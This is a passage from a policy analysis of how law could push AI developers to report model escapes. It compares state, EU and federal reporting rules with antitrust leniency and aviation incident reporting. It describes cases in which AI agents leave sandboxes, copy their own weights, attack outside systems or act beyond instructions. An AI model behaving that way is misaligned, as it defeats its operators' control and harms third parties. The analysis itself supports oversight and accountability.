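The confidentiality rules also don't prevent a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy of the report during a lawsuit. New York and Illinois do not let private parties sue over a violation of the reporting law itself. But all three states preserve existing rights and remedies under other laws, and complying with the reporting law does not reduce what a developer owes. The hospital could therefore still sue for negligence over its damaged records, and it could use the report as evidence if a court admitted it.

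Each year, the agencies must publish anonymized summaries of the incidents they review, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the definition is so narrow, the first summaries could be almost empty, and readers could not tell whether developers had hidden incidents or had none to report.

### The EU investigation of OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. At the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the attack.

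The attack arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because it led to no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers that sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

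OpenAI may have reported something it had no duty to report, and it now faces an investigation into whether it disclosed enough. Another developer might therefore decide not to report a secret escape if the law doesn't clearly require it to. However, the AI Office would probably have questioned OpenAI even without a report, because Hugging Face had published its account before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The investigation may also encourage developers that do report to be more thorough.

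The European rule would apply to the running case sooner than the state laws. Tens of millions of dollars in damage to a hospital's records could well count as serious harm to property, even if no patient was hurt. Before the copies damaged anything, the developer's duty to report would depend on how much weight a court gave the Commission's guidelines.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Copies of an escaped model on rented servers can attack systems in any country, so a developer might have to report an escape to the EU but not to the government of the country where the victims are.

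### Federal demands without a federal duty

Existing US federal law reaches escapes only by accident. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list several rules that could apply:

- Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they determine that it is material to investors.
- Healthcare, finance and some other companies must notify people or regulators when personal information leaks. All 50 states also have breach-notification laws.
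- The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives consumers about safety, for example by concealing known security weaknesses.

The running case might trigger none of these duties. A loss of $50 million may not be material to a very large developer, and some developers are not public companies. Copies can do a lot of damage without exposing personal information, and a developer that says nothing about its containment may not have deceived any consumers. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

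In October 2026, after Anthropic reported that its models had acted on real government websites, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately report any incident with their models and repair the damage. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. No reporting statute backed the demand, so there was no specified penalty for staying silent. A developer might still comply to stay on good terms with the government, which can be a major customer.

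The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An event is not a control incident if the main cause was an outsider's attack on the agent, for example through hidden instructions on a web page.

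These definitions fit escapes much better than the state laws do. The escape in our running example would count as a control incident as soon as the model left its sandbox. Developers could also share events in which the sandbox contained the model, but all reporting under the guidance is voluntary.

The guidance also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Hoefer points out that such a record could be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what a company knew and when. Negligence law might still give the guidance some force. If most developers adopted the practices, one that kept no proper logs would have trouble defending itself. That pressure would be weaker under strict liability.

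### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It had not become law by the end of November.

The bill borrows the states' definition of a critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of its parts, so any loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights would count. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The duty and its penalty would apply to every developer of a model above the computing threshold, regardless of revenue.

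The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear which escapes it covers. Read broadly, the term includes any model that leaves its sandbox. A narrower reading, like the United Nations panel's, excludes escapes that the operator can easily end. OpenAI could have ended the Hugging Face attack by stopping its tests, so a lawyer could argue that it never lost control. The running case would probably count under either reading, because the developer can't shut down copies on servers it doesn't operate.

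Under the bill, developers would report through a confidential channel at the Department of Commerce, which would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But the bill has no express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for incident reports, as it does for independent safety reviewers' assessments. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and could then sue for penalties themselves.

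A report might also lead to a suspension, which the running case leaves out. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. For a developer racing its competitors, losing its best model for six weeks could be worse than paying damages. The power to suspend might save lives after a dangerous escape, but it gives developers another reason to hide one.

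The bill would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State laws that do not single out AI developers would remain in force, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

### The penalties and the surcharge

With a detection probability of 0.1, the developer in the running case would report only if it faced a surcharge of at least $400 million for silence. The table shows how much of that amount each penalty would supply if the law covered the escape and the court imposed the maximum.

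| Rule | Penalty for silence | Added to the expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, one year after the deadline | $365 million | $36.5 million |
| EU, for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover | $600 million | $60 million |
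| Surcharge needed | $400 million | $40 million |

The state penalties are far too small to remove the incentive to stay silent. The developer saves $40 million by not reporting, and a California fine would reduce that saving by $100,000. In all three states, the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a large enough model would have a duty to report but would face no penalty under these laws for ignoring it.

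The European penalty could be large enough to deter the biggest developers from hiding an incident. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, which reaches $400 million for a company with a turnover of about $13.3 billion. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a developer could reasonably expect to pay much less for hiding an incident that might not have been reportable.

The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each further day as another violation, so after 400 days of silence the penalty could equal the surcharge. This gives a developer a strong reason to meet the deadline but a weaker one to come forward after missing it. A developer that had hidden an escape for 300 days could owe $300 million as soon as it disclosed the escape, but if it stayed silent, it would owe penalties only if somebody found out. A new chief executive who wanted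 to disclose an incident that a predecessor had hidden, as Uber's did, would have to accept the penalty or hope a court reduced it.

These calculations assume that companies treat a fine as just another expense, which they don't always do. Many managers would report an escape because the law required it. Hiding a reportable escape could also help a plaintiff win punitive damages, and lying about it could be a separate violation, since the state laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even a small fine may therefore change behavior more than the table suggests, but only for escapes that developers must report, and few have clearly qualified so far.

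### Employees who know about an escape

Raising the chance of discovery could encourage reporting more than raising the fine would, since the developer in the running case would report without any surcharge if the detection probability were 0.25. The engineer who read the logs is most likely to raise that probability.

California forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for senior managers to claim that they never knew. If an employee sues and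 shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection may not cover an engineer who only maintains test software, because it applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the developer did not have to report the escape, its silence was not a violation, so the engineer would have to show a danger of catastrophe to be protected. These provisions also do not protect an employee who goes to a journalist. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it too mainly covers reports of legal violations.

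Illinois has similar protections and also covers employees who report to its emergency management agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees must rely on the state's general employment law.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause either. An employee could report through its confidential channel, which any member of the public could use, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for doing so. State protections might survive, because the bill's ban on state rules covers reporting by developers, not the treatment of employees. But if the ban displaced SB 53's reporting duty, a Californian engineer could no longer base a claim for protection on a breach of that duty.

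## Antitrust leniency for the first firm to confess

Reporting laws penalize a developer that hides an escape. Competition authorities likewise punish firms that hide a cartel, but they promise to spare the first member that confesses. A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, usually to fix prices or divide up customers, and any member could reveal it.

The first firm to confess typically escapes prosecution or fines, while firms that confess later get a smaller reduction or none. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collects data on competition enforcement in 66 jurisdictions, and 61 of them have a leniency program.

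### Why cartel members race to confess

Suppose two firms have fixed prices. Each faces a fine of 200, and there is a 10 percent chance that the authority discovers the cartel by itself. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing, and if both confess at the same time, each pays half the fine. These figures come from a laboratory experiment in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008). The table shows what firm A expects to pay.

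| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays silent | 20 | 200 |
| Firm A confesses | 0 | 100 |

Firm A pays less by confessing, whatever firm B does. Firm B faces the same fines, so if nothing else mattered, both would confess and pay 100, even though each would have expected to pay only 20 if both had kept quiet.

Firms in a working cartel also have profits to protect. In the experiment, each firm earned 80 more per round at the most profitable cartel price than at the competitive price. If both stay silent for another round, each expects to gain 60 after allowing for the possible fine. Silence is now the better choice for firm A if it trusts firm B, and confession is better if it does not. If q is the chance that firm B confesses, silence is better only when

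60 × (1 − q) − 200 × q ≥ −100 × q

This holds when q is 0.375 or less. Suppose instead that the fine is 1,000 and the chance of discovery is 2 percent. The expected fine from discovery is still 20, but firm A should confess if it thinks the chance that firm B will confess is more than 11 percent. A large fine can therefore break up a cartel even if the authority rarely discovers cartels, because each firm has more to fear from its partner.

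### What the US Justice Department requires

The US Department of Justice began offering leniency in 1978, but prosecutors kept wide discretion over who received it. In 1993, its *Corporate Leniency Policy* promised leniency to any firm that confessed before an investigation and met six conditions. The reform also made clear that officers, directors and employees who came forward with the firm would not be prosecuted. The rate of applications then rose twentyfold, according to a Justice Department official cited in Lapenta's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023).

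In April 2022, after several years in which fewer firms had come forward, the department tightened the rules. Koenig (2022), in *DOJ Adds Promptness And Remediation To Leniency Program*, reported that firms would now have to report promptly and try to undo the harm they had caused. The current conditions, in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* rules, are that:

- the department has not heard about the cartel from anyone else
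- the firm reports the cartel promptly after discovering it
- the firm makes a full and candid confession as a company, not just through individual employees
- the firm cooperates throughout the investigation
- the firm does its best to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance program
- the firm did not coerce others into joining and clearly was not the cartel's leader or originator

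If a firm meets all six conditions, prosecutors will not charge it or any current staff who cooperate. A firm can also qualify later if it is the first to do so and the department does not yet have enough evidence to convict it, but then its staff are not guaranteed protection.

Individuals can apply for leniency separately before an investigation begins. A company may therefore be racing its own managers to confess, since they could go to prison. The department considers prison and other criminal penalties for individuals the best deterrent to antitrust crimes.

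A firm can apply before it finishes its internal investigation by asking for a marker, which holds its place in line while it gathers evidence. To get one, it must say that it has found some sign of a criminal violation, describe the conduct in general terms, and name itself and the industry. Under a marker system, a firm that waited a month to finish investigating, as OpenAI did in Australia, could lose its immunity.

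### Victims can still sue

Immunity from prosecution doesn't stop customers from suing over the inflated prices they paid. US antitrust law lets them recover three times their losses and collect the whole amount from any member of the cartel.

Suppose three firms each overcharge their own customers by $10 million. Any one of them could owe $90 million. Since 2004, the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA) has let a leniency applicant that also cooperates with the victims pay only single damages on its own sales, here $10 million. The other two firms are still liable for the remaining $80 million, so the victims lose nothing unless those firms can't pay.

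The European Union's 2014 damages directive protects leniency applicants differently. Courts can't order anyone to hand over a leniency statement for use in a damages claim. A firm with immunity must compensate its own direct and indirect customers, but it owes the cartel's other victims only what the remaining members cannot pay.

These rules still leave applicants at considerable risk of damages suits. Victims can read the authorities' published decisions, and Lapenta points out that authorities have some discretion over what they include. An applicant also has little reason to appeal, so the decision against it becomes final sooner than the decisions against the other cartel members, and it is the easiest firm to sue. Some economists would exempt the first applicant from damages entirely and make the other members pay its share.

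### Evidence from US cases and the laboratory

It is hard to measure whether leniency deters cartels, because nobody knows how many cartels exist. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used a model to infer the deterrent effect from all US cartel charges over 20 years. If leniency helps prosecutors find existing cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the leniency reform. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should then fall, because there are fewer left to find.

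Miller found this pattern around the 1993 reform. According to Lapenta's summary, discoveries rose immediately and then quickly returned to their earlier level. Miller still found the initial rise after controlling for the business cycle, the Justice Department's budget and the size of its fines.

The later fall is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 100 cartels before the reform and prosecutors found 10 percent of them each year. If they now find 20 percent and still discover ten a year, only 50 cartels remain. But if prosecutors came to rely on confessions and stopped searching, the share might have fallen back to 10 percent, and there could still be 100 cartels. Evidence from Europe is less favorable. Bigoni and colleagues cite a study by Brenner that found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

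In a laboratory, researchers can count every cartel. Bigoni and colleagues recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome and paired them anonymously as competing firms. In each round, a pair could form a cartel by discussing prices, and either player could then secretly undercut the agreed price. Players could report the cartel before or after they saw each other's prices. Each player played under only one set of rules, and the table compares the four main sets.

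| Rule | Pairs with a cartel in an average round | Cartels that a member reported in a given round |
|---|---|---|
| Cartels are legal | 96.1% | No reporting |
| Fines without leniency | 58.3% | 9.2% |
| Fines with leniency | 26.4% | 50.7% |
| Fines with leniency and a reward for a sole reporter | 23.0% | 93.7% |

Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone. Players who cheated on the agreed price usually reported the cartel in the same round, which protected them from the fine. Pairs were also less likely to form a new cartel after a conviction, probably because a secret report destroyed their trust in each other.

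However, leniency did not bring average prices below those in the group where cartels were legal. There were fewer cartels, but those that survived were more stable. Only rewards brought prices down to the competitive level.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011) varied the fine and the chance of discovery in an experiment with 256 students in Rome to find out what the players feared. When the fine was 1,000 and the authority had no chance of discovering a cartel by itself, attempts to form one were nearly 50 percentage points lower with leniency than in the group where cartels were legal, and about 26 points lower than under the same fine without leniency. Most of that 26-point difference probably came from fear of betrayal, since the authority could not catch anyone unaided.

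When the chance of discovery rose from zero to 2 percent, attempts fell by 16 points without leniency but by only 2.9 points with it, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. Players already worried about their partners paid little attention to the authority.

These experiments used small sums of money and simplified markets, and the students who took part had no careers or colleagues to protect. They also knew the exact size of the fine and the chance that the authority would discover a cartel on its own, which real firms don't know. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how the race to confess works than about how many real cartels it prevents.

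### Falling applications and the dispute over damages

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta. The decline began years before the pandemic, which reduced applications further. They later recovered somewhat, and OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. Applications fell by 20 percent in 2024, according to newer OECD figures that leave out the United States. Taken together, the yearly changes since 2015 suggest that applications were still a little more than a third below their 2015 level.

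One explanation for the decline in applications that bears directly on AI liability is that victims in many countries had begun to sue cartels, and confession protects a firm from fines but not from most damages. A survey of competition agencies by the International Competition Network (2019) found that private antitrust cases were increasing around the world. Business at OECD, which represents companies, lists private lawsuits among the likely causes of the decline, along with the cost of applying in several countries at once. Its members include potential defendants, so they have an interest in limiting damages.

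The timing partly supports this explanation. Lapenta examined nine European countries that received many leniency applications and had recently made it easier for victims to sue. Applications fell in most of them afterwards, but in some the decline had begun before the change, and in others applications later rose again. Competition Policy International (2022) notes that applications fell just as steeply in the United States, where victims had been able to sue for decades. The US rules on damages had not recently changed, so they can't easily explain a new decline.

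Experiments can isolate the effect of damages. Lapenta describes one by Bodnar and colleagues in which firms in three-member cartels could apply for leniency. When victims could claim damages, applications fell noticeably and cartels became more stable, but the drop in applications was not statistically significant. Competition Policy International also mentions experimental evidence that shielding the confessing firm from damages increases leniency applications.

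France offers an example of such protection, but its effect is hard to isolate. LexBlog's *The French Competition Authority Publishes Its Third Study on the Leniency Procedure* (2026) credits changes made in 2023, including limits on applicants' liability for damages, with contributing to a rise in applications. But the rise began in 2020, and the same changes also sped up the processing of applications. Some of those the authority consulted opposed a further limit because other cartel members would have to pay damages and could not recover a share from the first applicant. They thought this could discourage later applicants.

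Other causes are possible. Cartels may have become rarer, or authorities may have come to rely too heavily on confessions. Between 2006 and 2017, all but two of the cartel investigations that led to a European Commission decision began with an application for immunity. If firms notice that an authority seldom finds a cartel without help, they have less reason to confess. The threat of prison may also discourage confessions. After Australia introduced prison sentences for cartel offenses in 2009, it received fewer leniency applications over the next four years, possibly because cartel members became more careful to prevent defections.

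Damages probably discourage some confessions, since they can be a large part of what a confessing firm pays, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the decline. According to Lapenta, the dominant view is that private lawsuits weaken leniency. But Lapenta also describes a model by Lai in which the effect depends on how a lawsuit begins. Damages make confession more expensive if victims sue only after an authority has acted on a confession, but they make silence riskier if victims can discover a cartel and sue on their own.

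The same distinction applies to AI escapes. If a hospital would learn whose model damaged its records only from the developer's own report, the risk of a lawsuit makes reporting more expensive. But the developer has a reason to report first if the hospital can trace the attack without help and sue anyway. Strict liability makes both kinds of lawsuit easier to win, so its effect on reporting depends partly on which kind is more common.

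### A developer with nobody to race

The developer in the running case has no partner that might confess first, so only the column of the two-firm table in which firm B stays silent applies to it. Immunity would save it an expected fine of 20, so it would still do better to confess if fines were its only concern, but it also has to pay victims.

Suppose leniency removed all $20 million in fines and reputational harm that a developer incurs by reporting. This assumption favors leniency, because no regulator can restore a company's reputation. The developer would still pay $50 million in damages if it reported, compared with an expected $30 million if it stayed silent, so it would keep quiet.

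The experiments also suggest that leniency would be less effective without a race to confess first. When the authority had little or no chance of finding a cartel, much of leniency's effect came from fear of betrayal. A regulator dealing with a lone developer can't rely on that fear, so it needs another way to find escapes.

A developer regains some of the incentive to confess first when someone else knows about the incident. A cloud provider, victim, employee or testing vendor could disclose it before the developer does. One testing vendor knew of incidents at four developers in 2026. In the running case, the developer reports once the chance of exposure passes about 23 percent. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of tracing the copies without help, the developer will report if a witness has a 15 percent chance of talking. If leniency also removed the $20 million, an 8 percent chance would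 be enough. These figures assume that the witness talks only after the harm has reached $300 million. Earlier disclosure would be less of a threat because the developer would face a smaller bill.

Unlike a cartel member, a witness has no punishment to escape and so no reason to hurry to report. An engineer who read the logs did nothing wrong and doesn't need immunity, and a testing vendor may prefer to protect its relationship with its client.

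A reward could give witnesses a reason to report an escape. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* describes a US program that can pay antitrust whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the fine when it exceeds $1 million. The program made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026, in a case about rigged bids on an online used-vehicle auction platform. The law firm notes the argument that companies may apply for leniency sooner if they fear that employees or customers will report them. But if the fine for an AI escape grew each day, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, a reward based on the size of the fine could encourage delay, because a witness who did not expect anyone else to report first could earn more by waiting.

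Covering up an escape may resemble a cartel more closely than the escape itself does. If a developer and its testing vendor agree to say nothing, both have acted deliberately and each depends on the other's silence. Immunity for whichever reported first could make them distrust each other. But that would work only if both faced punishment, and the state reporting laws put the duty to report escapes on developers.

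Some of the Justice Department's conditions would also make little sense for a lone developer. As the only participant, it could never show that it was not the originator. It could also fail the condition that the authority has heard nothing from anyone else. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it, so a developer in OpenAI's position might be too late for the strongest protection by the time it discovered its own involvement. The rule for late applicants, which depends on how much evidence the authority has against the firm, would fit such a case better.

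Damages relief is even harder to transfer. When ACPERA reduces what one cartel member owes, the others still have to pay the victims. If a law reduced what a lone developer owed, the hospital would bear the loss unless lawmakers found another source of money. Ordinary damages for an escape also aren't tripled, as antitrust damages are, so a court could waive only punitive damages, if there were any.

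Firms choose to form cartels, and if they expected forgiveness whenever they confessed, some might form cartels they would otherwise have avoided. This is one reason to reserve full immunity for the first firm to confess. An AI developer, by contrast, doesn't choose to have its model escape, so leniency can't encourage it to arrange an escape, but it can make the developer less willing to spend money on containment.

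Leniency may only slightly weaken a developer's reason to prevent escapes if the developer still pays damages. Suppose the chance of detection in the running case is 20 percent. Without leniency, silence has an expected cost of $60 million and reporting costs $70 million, so the developer hides the escape. If leniency removes the $20 million penalty, reporting costs $50 million and the developer reports. An escape then costs the developer $10 million less, which slightly weakens its reason to prevent one, but early reporting prevents $250 million in harm to other people.

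The case for leniency is weaker when a developer has taken a deliberate risk. If managers knew about the gap in the sandbox and ran the test anyway to save time, they chose to risk an escape even though they didn't intend one. Automatic forgiveness would lower the expected penalty for that choice, much as it would for joining a cartel.

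## Aviation's protected incident reports

Antitrust leniency works best when several firms share a secret, but American aviation authorities have decades of experience with mistakes that only one person may know about. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report it to the space agency NASA. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then learns of the mistake some other way, it will usually waive the penalty.

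That arrangement covers individuals. Airline employees can also report through their companies, and the companies can report to the FAA. The three programs offer different protections, though people often treat them as one. An AI developer most resembles the companies.

### A warning that reached only one airline

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington through cloud and turbulence. The crew descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* explains that the overhead view on their chart gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet for that stretch, while the side view showed only the 1,800 feet that applied closer in. The captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, but the crew decided it didn't apply because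 a controller had cleared them for the approach.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate in the same place. They reported it to United's new internal safety program, which warned the airline's other pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the FAA heard about it too, but nobody had a dependable way to pass the warning to other airlines.

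Nobody had hidden the near miss. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, found that the FAA had known about confusing air traffic terminology for several years, and listed its failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing factor. The crash is therefore better evidence for sharing warnings than for protecting the people who give them. The closest AI parallel is a developer that finds and fixes a flaw in its test environment while its competitors keep using the same setup.

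The FAA set up a reporting program in April 1975 but soon recognized that pilots would hesitate to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. It asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA began in April 1976, and the FAA pays for the work.

### Three programs, three sets of promises

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) |
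|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else | Employees of a participating airline or other aviation company | Airlines and other companies the FAA regulates |
| Who receives the report | NASA | A committee from the company, the FAA and usually a union | The FAA |
| What the reporter gains | Anonymity, and no fine or suspension | Corrective or administrative action in place of a penalty | A letter of correction in place of a fine |
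| What it excludes | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and cases that show a lack of competence | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety | Deliberate violations, and violations the FAA already knew about or the company has not stopped |

The employee program depends on an agreement between the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union. It can produce fixes that suit a particular company. But NASA's paper *ASRS*, written around 2002, warns that worries about liability can distort an internal investigation even when employees have limited immunity. A company may also suppress findings that embarrass it or help its competitors. Most of the airline programs the paper describes supported sharing their data with NASA, which reduces the risk of suppression.

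Under the company program, an airline must tell the FAA promptly about a violation, stop it immediately and agree on a lasting fix. These conditions resemble those for antitrust leniency, except that the airline doesn't have to report before anyone else does. In the running case, the developer is like the airline, while the engineer who read the logs is more like the pilot who writes to NASA.

### One pilot's report

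Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* how he once clipped the corner of restricted airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. He reported the mistake to NASA. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the agencies now handle such a report:

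1. The pilot files within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, in both cases with the pilot's name attached.
3. If it describes neither, they time-stamp the strip that carries his name and return it to him without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify him or the other people involved.
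4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA then alerts the FAA and others who need to know.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can open a case, but it can't use the report. The pilot produces his strip to prove that he filed on time, and he avoids a fine or suspension.

The FAA can still find that the pilot committed a violation. The waiver removes only the penalty, which AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, distinguishes from the finding. A pilot with such a finding in the previous five years can't get another waiver.

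The ten days used to run from the date of the flight. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that the FAA relaxed the rule to allow for pilots who discover a mistake later. The deadline also runs from when a pilot "should have been aware" of the mistake, so a pilot can't extend it by ignoring obvious signs. Under a similar rule, AI developers that left their test logs unread would risk losing protection.

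The waiver also requires that the violation be "inadvertent and not deliberate". AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat* warns pilots about this phrase, which the Ninth Circuit interpreted narrowly in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982). The court explained that a person who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but a person who chooses to leave the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if he never meant it to spill. By that reasoning, managers who knew about a gap in their sandbox and ran the test anyway would get no waiver, even if they didn't intend the model to escape.

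### Why a pilot loses little by reporting

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance the FAA will notice a pilot's mistake and suspend him for 60 days. He then faces an average of three days' suspension if he stays silent, but only some paperwork if he reports the mistake to NASA. Reporting doesn't make the FAA more likely to catch him, because NASA won't pass on his name, so he is better off filing even if the chance of detection is tiny.

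The developer in the running case would still owe damages even if its fines were waived, and its report is useful only if others act on it. Cloud providers must look for copies of a particular model, so they need details that victims could also use to identify whom to sue.

The pilot also knows that others may have seen him. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar without any report, whereas an AI oversight body that relies on volunteers cannot observe AI systems this way. He mentions one partial exception, in which a cloud firewall caught an agent belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba. The training team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident and identified its own agent only after comparing the firewall's records with the training run's. Accascina concedes the point about visibility but replies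 that a shared record of incidents would still be better than none.

Eric Eisenbraun devoted a law review article, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, to whether immunity was the vital provision. The waiver isn't the only reason people report. About 42 percent of reports don't involve rule violations, according to AOPA, so those reporters had no penalty to avoid. Some of the others may also have reported mainly for safety, but nobody can tell how many would have reported without the waiver.

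### What the reports can show

Reports to NASA rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The aviation news service AIN (2025) reported that they averaged 11,000 a month by 2025. The FAA said in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management. This record probably helps explain why people keep filing reports.

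Some groups in aviation send far more reports than others. In March 1996, NASA received 2,568 reports, of which airline pilots sent 1,815. Mechanics, cabin crew, military personnel and others together sent 33. NASA does not verify the reports, and its staff acknowledge that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of incidents. A hundred reports about a confusing taxiway sign are a good reason to look at the sign, but nobody can tell from them how often pilots misread it.

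Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs an employee reporting program for smaller operators, recorded 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. In its annual overview, the foundation treated the decline in reports as a sign of better safety, though it planned to check whether people were tiring of reporting. Earlier that year it had acknowledged that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN thought this could be the likelier explanation, because reports to NASA remained high. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) concluded that the data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much it had changed.

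Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of events people report. Wei and Heim cite a study that put the figure at 91 percent for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, using reports from one main system and at least ten others. But a pilot who hits a goose has usually done nothing wrong, and the collision may leave visible damage, so this high rate is weak evidence of how often people report their own mistakes when no one else has noticed them.

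It is even harder to establish whether protected reporting has reduced crashes. After the TWA crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. It credits this equipment and its successor with helping cut crashes like TWA's from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Because the warning equipment and the reporting system were introduced at about the same time, comparing crash rates before and after can't separate their effects.

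There is better evidence that the reports uncover hazards. By about 2002, NASA had sent roughly 4,000 alerts on matters such as airport facilities, charts and aircraft equipment. NASA is certain that the system has saved lives, which is plausible, but a count of alerts can't show how many crashes they prevented.

### Southwest's missed inspections

The program for companies failed seriously in 2007. On March 15, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The airline had flown those planes on 59,791 flights since June 2006. The program required Southwest to stop the violation at once, but the airline flew the same planes on another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. It later found cracks in six of the planes.

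The FAA's lead maintenance inspector for Southwest knew the planes were still flying. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress in 2008 that the lead inspector had also encouraged the airline to disclose the violation formally so it could avoid a penalty. The case became public because two other FAA inspectors complained and a House committee investigated. In March 2008, a year after the disclosure, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009, or about $122 per flight.

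The program's written conditions were sensible, but the official responsible for enforcing them didn't. The inspector general recommended that a second supervisor review disclosures before the FAA accepted them. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it waived a fine because a developer claimed to have shut down every escaped copy. The developer might be wrong or lying, and an official who worked with the developer every week might believe the claim too readily.

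One scandal doesn't show how often companies abused the program. Many disclosures may have led to repairs the FAA would otherwise never have known were needed. But the people who exposed this abuse worked inside the agency and could read its files. If a regulator keeps companies' reports confidential, outsiders have little chance of noticing if it is too lenient.

### When victims ask for the reports

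The FAA's promises bind only the FAA. Crash victims can still ask a court for an airline's safety reports, and American courts have disagreed about whether the airline must hand them over.

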